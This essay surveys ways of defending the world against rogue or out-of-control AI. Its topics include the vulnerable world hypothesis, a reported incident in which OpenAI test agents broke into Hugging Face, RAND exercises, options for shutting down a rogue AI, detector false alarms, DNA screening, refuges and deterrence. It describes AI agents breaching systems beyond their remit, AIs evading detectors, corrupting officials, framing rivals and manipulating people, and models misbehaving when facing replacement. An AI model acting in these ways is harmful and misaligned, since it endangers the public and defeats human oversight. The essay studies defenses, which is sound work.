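An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if people controlled some AGIs but not others, the controlled ones would often fail to stop the rest. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI with the powers it would need to stop the others, and the defenders may run short of resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would solve these problems.

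The law could also hold defenders back, according to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay written partly with AI. A hostile AI can ignore the law, break into servers and hire people with stolen money. A security company's defensive AI may have few legal options outside its clients' machines, and a police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own country. But defenders who obey the law may get money, public credibility and help from the authorities.

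If Byrnes is right, only extreme measures remain: governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, someone could release a friendly AGI that fights other AGIs without accepting human correction, or the world could build an enormous defense system after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, so his argument is stronger against resilience than for detecting and stopping attackers.

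Whether defenses work depends largely on how capable the hostile AI is. In a comment on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, Seth Herd accepts that they could work against AGI, but not against a system that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. He expects defenses to provide months or years of safety.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for stopping attackers in advance. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if building one had taken only glass, metal and a battery, so that any student could have destroyed a city.

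His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world develops far stronger policing and global governance. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

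Less drastic measures would not be enough against the easy bomb. Other scientists would rediscover the secret, and nobody could remove all the glass and batteries from the world. Threats of punishment would not deter everyone, because a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since a technology might be so destructive that a handful of users could destroy civilization.

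The police would therefore have to stop nearly all of them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9 percent, eight would still succeed. For a 50 percent chance of losing no city, the police would have to stop about 99.991 percent.

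Bostrom describes how such policing might work: everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP. A dangerous discovery might leave governments only hours or days to act, so they would have to build the system in advance, though they could keep it on standby.

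Bostrom also warns that a despot could use the tags to prevent a rebellion. Every country would have to take part, which might require a world government. If that government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin thinks worldwide surveillance cannot work unless one power dominates all the others, which he does not want. Without such a power, a country that tries to watch everyone for its own safety also becomes a threat to its rivals. They may respond by hiding their work or building up their own forces, which leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

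His other objection is that a powerful AI could take over a central defense system and use it to attack. Tags that can find someone building a bomb can also find everyone organizing against the AI. Buterin has the same worry about relying on a single dominant AI for protection, because people would have no countermeasures if it turned against them. He also expects partly effective defenses to deter some attacks, because an AI that already has a lot of power would risk losing it if the attack failed.

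These are good reasons not to build a worldwide surveillance system, but they don't provide a defense against Bostrom's easy bomb. Filters and respirators can limit a pandemic, whereas no wall or shelter would protect whole cities from bombs that anyone could make. Buterin wants a "larger share" of defense to go toward making the world less vulnerable, which leaves room for some detecting and stopping of attackers.

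Interdiction doesn't have to be central, either. Companies can watch their own networks, and AI developers can watch their own agents.

### The Hugging Face attack

Both kinds of monitoring played a part in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident with The Record's account in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

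| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 | The compromise ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | 5 |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own company | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI links that activity to the break-in and begins containment | 9 |
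| 21 | OpenAI publicly says its models were responsible | 10 |

Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight Chinese AI model, which anyone can download and run. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it on about its first day. The case supports Buterin's view that defenders benefit when capable AI is widely available.

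OpenAI took much longer to notice, even though the agents were its own. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack's effects. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. An attack that doubled every day would grow about 500-fold in that time.

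Hugging Face could be protected without knowing where the agents came from, but stopping them at their source required attribution. Blocking them at Hugging Face would not protect other targets, and they had also attacked one other outside service.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. On 26 August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period ends six days before OpenAI noticed anything, so their review does not explain the delay.

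One incident can't show how long attribution usually takes. This one may have been easier than most, because OpenAI had its own records to search and was willing to come forward. If an AI were running on stolen or secretly rented computers, it's possible that no company would recognize it as its own.

Learning who was responsible also changed what the victim wanted to do. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police as an attack by a stranger. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and the two companies worked together on the response. A wrong guess about who was responsible could be much more dangerous between governments.

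### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises that tested how US leaders might respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin. Each exercise lasted about two hours and had a different group of players. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials, took the roles of the president's senior security advisers.

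At the start of the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators have traced it to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide, have taken over factories and do not communicate.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

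| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

A government can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted a way to attribute attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered.

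Many players thought that once the agents had spread as far as the story described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communication networks they needed to organize a response. Players in all four exercises wanted a private channel to China set up before the crisis.

RAND deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercises show how much attribution matters to people making these decisions, but not how hard it would be in practice. Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises could give players a tool for rapid attribution, to test whether identifying the attacker sooner leads to better choices.

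### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Suppose investigators identify the attacker as a rogue AI, but copies of it are already running all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) examines three things the United States might do alone and at short notice, and finds serious problems with all of them.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the pulse's strength tenfold, so computers in a data center might survive while the power grid outside failed. People would then lose equipment they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear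 powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not copy itself further or coordinate its copies. But Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time. Engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of many of its parts, and it runs through hundreds of undersea cables, more than 1,000 exchange points, satellites and private links.

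Governments might more easily disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because US organizations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the address list would keep many connections working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Any shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to coordinate their work.

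The last option is to use specialized AI against the rogue one. Some programs could copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power. Others could hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. If their makers restricted them tightly, they might lose to an opponent without such limits, but without tight restrictions they might escape control themselves. One advantage of the hunting programs is that they could openly use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

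These findings apply only after an AI has spread worldwide. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, which could work well while the AI is still in a few known places. He concludes that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis and, above all, try to prevent one. His results also make early detection more valuable, because a government that finds the AI early might need only a local measure.

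### A million false alarms

Detecting a hostile AI early requires monitoring a great deal of harmless activity. Suppose people worldwide start a billion AI agent sessions in a day, and 1,000 of them are hostile. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 percent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
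| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 999 million |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking a single day's alarms would take about 21,000 people working eight hours each. Bostrom thought that after the loss of several cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Jailing everyone behind a flagged session would mean jailing about 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one. Reducing that to a hundred would require a detector that wrongly flags only about 0.01 percent of harmless sessions.

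A second detector with the same error rates could help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Running it on the flagged sessions would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 980 real ones, so roughly half the remaining alarms would be real. But two detectors trained on the same examples would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second might remove very few false alarms.

How accurate a detector must be also depends on what happens after an alarm. Pausing a million sessions for a few minutes would be a small nuisance affecting one session in 1,000, while arresting a million people a day would be unacceptable. AI companies can therefore act on much weaker evidence than the police can, as long as they can restart a session that turns out to be harmless.

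The ten hostile sessions that the detector misses may matter more than the false alarms. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10 percent, and the same risk would recur the next day. The 99 percent catch rate may also fall, because a capable attacker would learn what the detector flags and avoid it.

### What if the attacker reaches the investigators?

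Someone has to decide which alarms to act on, and a captured official can make that decision in the attacker's favor. The official could shut down an investigation that was getting close to the attacker, or name the attacker's honest opponents as suspects. Better surveillance would make this worse, because an official who abused it would need less help from others. In 2024, a South Korean intelligence official refused to help arrest politicians, but a network of tags like Bostrom's could have located them without that official. Two-person rules and personnel screening could protect the people who run such a system, but these safeguards would have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

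False information can prevent a government from stopping an attacker even if every official is honest. Suppose investigators think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack, then find traces that point to China. Such traces would turn up 90 percent of the time if China were responsible. If they would turn up only 5 percent of the time after an attack by an AI, the chance that China did it rises to about 95 percent. But if an AI would plant them 60 percent of the time, the chance is only 60 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Investigators who overlooked the possibility of a frame-up would be far too confident that China was responsible, and their government might threaten China when China was the country whose help it needed most.

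An attacker who changes what people want may never be detected. otto.barten and Martin note that a police AI could not stop a takeover that broke no law, such as one that worked entirely through manipulation. The victims would not report it, and a detector would face Wei Dai's problem of telling manipulation from useful argument. It would also have to sort through far more material than the billion sessions above.

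Detecting and stopping an attacker is therefore most useful when the attacker wants to cause an irreversible harm, such as a lethal pandemic, but has not yet corrupted the officials and records that could expose the plan. A careful attacker would corrupt them first. Many of the same officials would lead the response to an outbreak and rely on the same records, so one successful deception could disable both the search for the attacker and the recovery.

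## What else can be done before the harm occurs?

Defenders can make some attacks harder or less damaging without knowing who might carry them out. They can control materials an attacker would need, slow irreversible decisions, keep people and records out of reach, or give potential attackers good reason to expect to fail. Each measure works against only some attacks. For example, controls on DNA don't stop persuasive lies, and an island refuge doesn't free a government whose officials have been captured.

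### Screening orders for DNA

To make a virus from a digital design, someone has to turn the design into genetic material, which many laboratories order from companies that make DNA and RNA to specification. Some of these companies screen each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it.

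Screening began as a voluntary practice, which Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus, in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In April 2024 the US government announced that it would make screening a condition of federal research funding. A presidential order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Gammack, a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the voluntary system depends on companies' good faith, and that a company that skips the checks may win the order.

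The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that verified software hasn't approved. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

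Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) gives the reactions of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

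Congress could extend screening to every supplier in the country. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to committee in January, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial interest in a law because it would impose the same costs on competitors that now avoid them. In mid-November the bill was still pending, and NTI urged Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in its next term.

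About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and a purely American rule would leave them free to set their own standards. The European Commission has included DNA synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling in its market, foreign suppliers might adopt it without a treaty.

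Screening software also has to recognize dangerous sequences. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, researchers used AI to redesign proteins, and some of the new sequences got past screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. But software that passes a test this year may fail one next year, so somebody has to keep paying for updates.

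In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that the nonprofit Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen for dangerous sequences, and 90 percent of suppliers will recognize them in realistic tests. If 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous order, such an order placed with a randomly chosen company would still have a 28 percent chance of going through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers might fail to stop them.

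NIST will maintain a single list of dangerous sequences and a single method for identifying them. This should prevent suppliers from choosing weak software, but if the list contained a mistake or an attacker altered it, every supplier could miss the same sequence.

### Waiting before an irreversible decision

Screening can't stop an official from making a disastrous decision, but a waiting period gives colleagues time to find out that somebody has deceived the official. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why such a delay can be worthwhile. If a project would permanently destroy a natural area and people expect to learn more about its costs and benefits, building now gives up the chance to use what they learn. Keeping that chance has a value, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind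 taking risks.

Suppose officials can release genetically modified mosquitoes that would spread permanently. The mosquitoes have a 70 percent chance of being safe and ending a disease, a benefit of 100, and a 30 percent chance of damaging crops and wildlife, a loss of 150. A two-year trial would show whether they are safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90.

| Decision | If safe (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Average result |
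|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | +100 | −150 | +25 |
| Wait for the trial, release only if safe | +90 | 0 | +63 |

Waiting is worth far more than releasing the mosquitoes now because it lets officials avoid the harmful case. Officials who compare only the first two rows will release them, because 25 is better than 0. If they could recall the mosquitoes and limit the damage to 10, releasing them now would be worth 67, slightly more than waiting. If they learned nothing from the trial and then released the mosquitoes anyway, the average result of waiting would fall to 18. An attacker who could falsify the trial would therefore remove the main reason to wait.

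Gun laws provide some evidence that delays prevent irreversible harm. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) used changes in US state laws since 1970 to estimate that making buyers wait for a handgun reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent, presumably because some buyers calm down. A delay won't calm an attacker who has planned for years, but officials whom the attacker has persuaded might change their minds. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on political opinions mostly faded within months.

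Some countries already require repeated votes. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Finland has a similar rule, but five-sixths of the members voting can declare an amendment urgent and skip the election. A second vote protects a country only if people can still vote freely when it is held. Germany's Enabling Act, for example, would have faced no legal opposition in a second vote a year later.

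Delay can also become a habit, and keeping an option open can carry its own risk of irreversible harm. In 1996 the members of the World Health Organization agreed to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus by 1999, but they have kept postponing the destruction. Researchers have used the time to study drugs and vaccines, but the virus could have escaped in any of those years.

Waiting does the most harm when damage is growing quickly, as in an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy in general, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

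Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes staged authorization for responding to a rogue AI. Defenders would start by monitoring and by isolating particular systems, then cut off data centers or parts of the network, and as a last resort shut down the power supply. Each step would need higher-level approval than the one before. He wants very strong evidence before anyone cuts the power, but admits that it may not arrive quickly and that some incidents could move faster than people can decide.

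For accidents in which AI systems react to each other too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on US stock exchanges when prices plunge. A false alarm does little harm if operators can soon restart the system, so nobody needs to approve the pause. He generally opposes triggering a widespread blackout automatically, because a false alarm could be catastrophic, but would consider it if people had already lost the ability to coordinate a response. An attacker who could fake that loss of coordination could then cause the blackout.

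### Islands, shelters and archives

A refuge is meant to keep some people out of reach of an attack, even if it succeeds elsewhere. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned away ships and recorded no deaths from the disease. In neighboring Western Samoa, which let in an infected ship from New Zealand, influenza killed about a fifth of the population.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson asked which countries could do the same today. They compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, then New Zealand and Iceland, with the others well behind. The ranking doesn't capture how quickly a government would close its borders, which might matter more than any of those factors. In RAND's silent scenario, the disease would probably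 have arrived before anyone knew to close the borders.

An isolated island would also run short of goods it doesn't make. New Zealand produces far more food than its people eat, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its diesel and petrol. Its farms, trucks and fishing boats would have to manage on stored fuel or substitutes. Medicines and machine parts would become scarce too. Letting in a few cargo ships could ease these shortages, but each ship would bring some risk. If every ship had an independent 0.1 percent chance of bringing in the disease, 50 ships would create a 5 percent risk and 1,000 ships a 63 percent risk. New Zealand kept COVID-19 from spreading for most of 2020 and early 2021, but never regained control after the Delta variant got through in August 2021.

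Smaller refuges could protect essential staff. In the spring of 2020, some operators of New York State's power grid volunteered to live at their control centers for weeks to avoid catching COVID-19. It is hard to ensure that nobody in such a group is infected at the start. In December 2021 the virus infected about two thirds of the 25 people at Belgium's Antarctic research station, although they had been vaccinated, quarantined and tested repeatedly. If the disease had been as deadly as the one RAND imagines, too few of them would have survived to run the station.

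It is unclear how much purpose-built refuges would add. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead argued that there are relatively few scenarios in which they would decide whether humanity recovers, partly because submarines, remote settlements and isolated peoples already serve as refuges. Purpose-built refuges are also better suited to a disease than to an enemy that looks for survivors. In the scenario *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the people in bunkers and on submarines.

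Archives can protect records as refuges protect people. The NotPetya cyberattack wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled who could use which of Maersk's computer systems. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a copy offline. Seeds can be backed up too. After the Syrian war cut scientists off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicate seeds from a vault in Norway in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

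The scientists could do this because they still had land, money and training. A manual for a vaccine factory would be of little use to survivors without a factory. An archive controlled by one government could disappear if an attacker captured that government. An archive could also show later generations what their ancestors valued, but they might still prefer their own values.

### Making success doubtful

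A defense that often fails might still deter an attacker who has a lot to lose, because it makes success less certain. This is why Vitalik Buterin thinks air filters and rapid tests could discourage a powerful AI from starting a biological war, even though he expects such a war to be extremely dangerous even for people who have these protections. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment, which relies on retaliation.

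To see when it works, give the attacker's best outcome a value of 100 and complete failure a value of 0, and let *v* be the value of its present position. If it cares only about the average result, it will attack when

chance of success > *v* / 100.

An AI whose position is worth 80 will attack only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. Defenses that reduce the chance from 95 to 60 percent would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. The same defenses would not deter an AI whose position is worth 5, because it would attack with any chance above 5 percent, and an AI with nothing to lose would attack with any chance at all.

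Gruetzemacher warns that AI systems could end up in this position if they know that people will soon replace them, perhaps with a model whose goals are closer to what people want. Such a system might take large risks while it still can. Developers who discover that a model is dangerous are the most likely to replace it, so deterrence could weaken just when they need it. One response is to give the model something to lose. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models. One of its reasons was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It is unclear whether a model would value being stored, since a stored model can't pursue any goal.

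Deterrence also depends on the attacker knowing about the defenses and judging them accurately. An overconfident AI might attack and fail, doing great harm to everyone. Some human attackers would go ahead even if they expected to die.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's wider aim is to keep recovery possible after people lose control of an AI. He adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Response plans can help only when control can still be regained. For the other cases, he wants experts to list in advance what would make recovery impossible, then change the physical world so that recovery would be possible.

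In one of his examples, robots would stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment that people control. The robots' hardware would enforce this requirement, so an AI couldn't remove it by changing the software. In another, large power plants and grids would have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack could disable, and restarting them would take two people on site. An AI that had seized the robots or the grid might then be unable to keep them. He borrows the underlying idea from Vermeer and Heitzenrater, and it has the same weakness here, because the AI could still try to persuade the people who give the permission.

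He also wants to make drastic containment bearable. Suppose leaders think an uncontrolled AI might kill 100 million people unless they cut the power. If the blackout would kill 5 million people, it saves lives on average only if the threat is more than 5 percent likely to be real. With stored food, medicines and backup power, the blackout might kill 200,000, and the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent. Leaders could then act sooner and on weaker evidence. An AI would also have more reason to believe that they would act, which should help to deter it.

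A lower threshold makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, though, and a captured leader could be more tempted to cause a blackout if the country could survive it. Stopping the AI may not end the emergency. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI might hide copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when the power returned, so people would have to find and remove the copies before ending the containment. He says one sure method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely.

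Gruetzemacher calls such preparations politically easier than slowing AI development. This seems right for food stocks, which would be useful in many disasters. It is less convincing for controls on robots and power grids, which manufacturers and governments around the world would have to adopt. He accepts that many of these measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them, and he doesn't know which organization could run the program. The framework also doesn't explain how anyone would detect or confirm a loss of control, and nobody has tested the framework.

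### Does better defense favor the defender?

Critics argue that the advantage between attackers and defenders depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants, while people who want to speed up defensive technology often assume that cheaper and better defenses will make attacks fail. Suppose that a hospital can spend $1 million on security and force an attacker to spend $3 million to break in. The defender spends less than the attacker at any single hospital, but if the attacker needs to break into only one of 1,000 hospitals, the defenders together have to spend $1 billion to stop a $3 million attack.

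A defense can also make it safer for its owner to attack. A government with a biological weapon may hold back because the disease would spread to its own people. If it secretly vaccinated them, that restraint would disappear. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized a similar danger in 1972, when they agreed to limit defenses against ballistic missiles. A country with good missile defenses might strike first, expecting to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. Fearing this, a rival might strike even earlier.

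Air filters and respirators are less dangerous in this respect if every country can buy them, because no government then gains much protection that its rivals lack. They also make little difference to a rogue AI's safety, since it can't catch a disease. But for the same reason, an AI lacks one of the strongest motives human attackers have for not using biological weapons.
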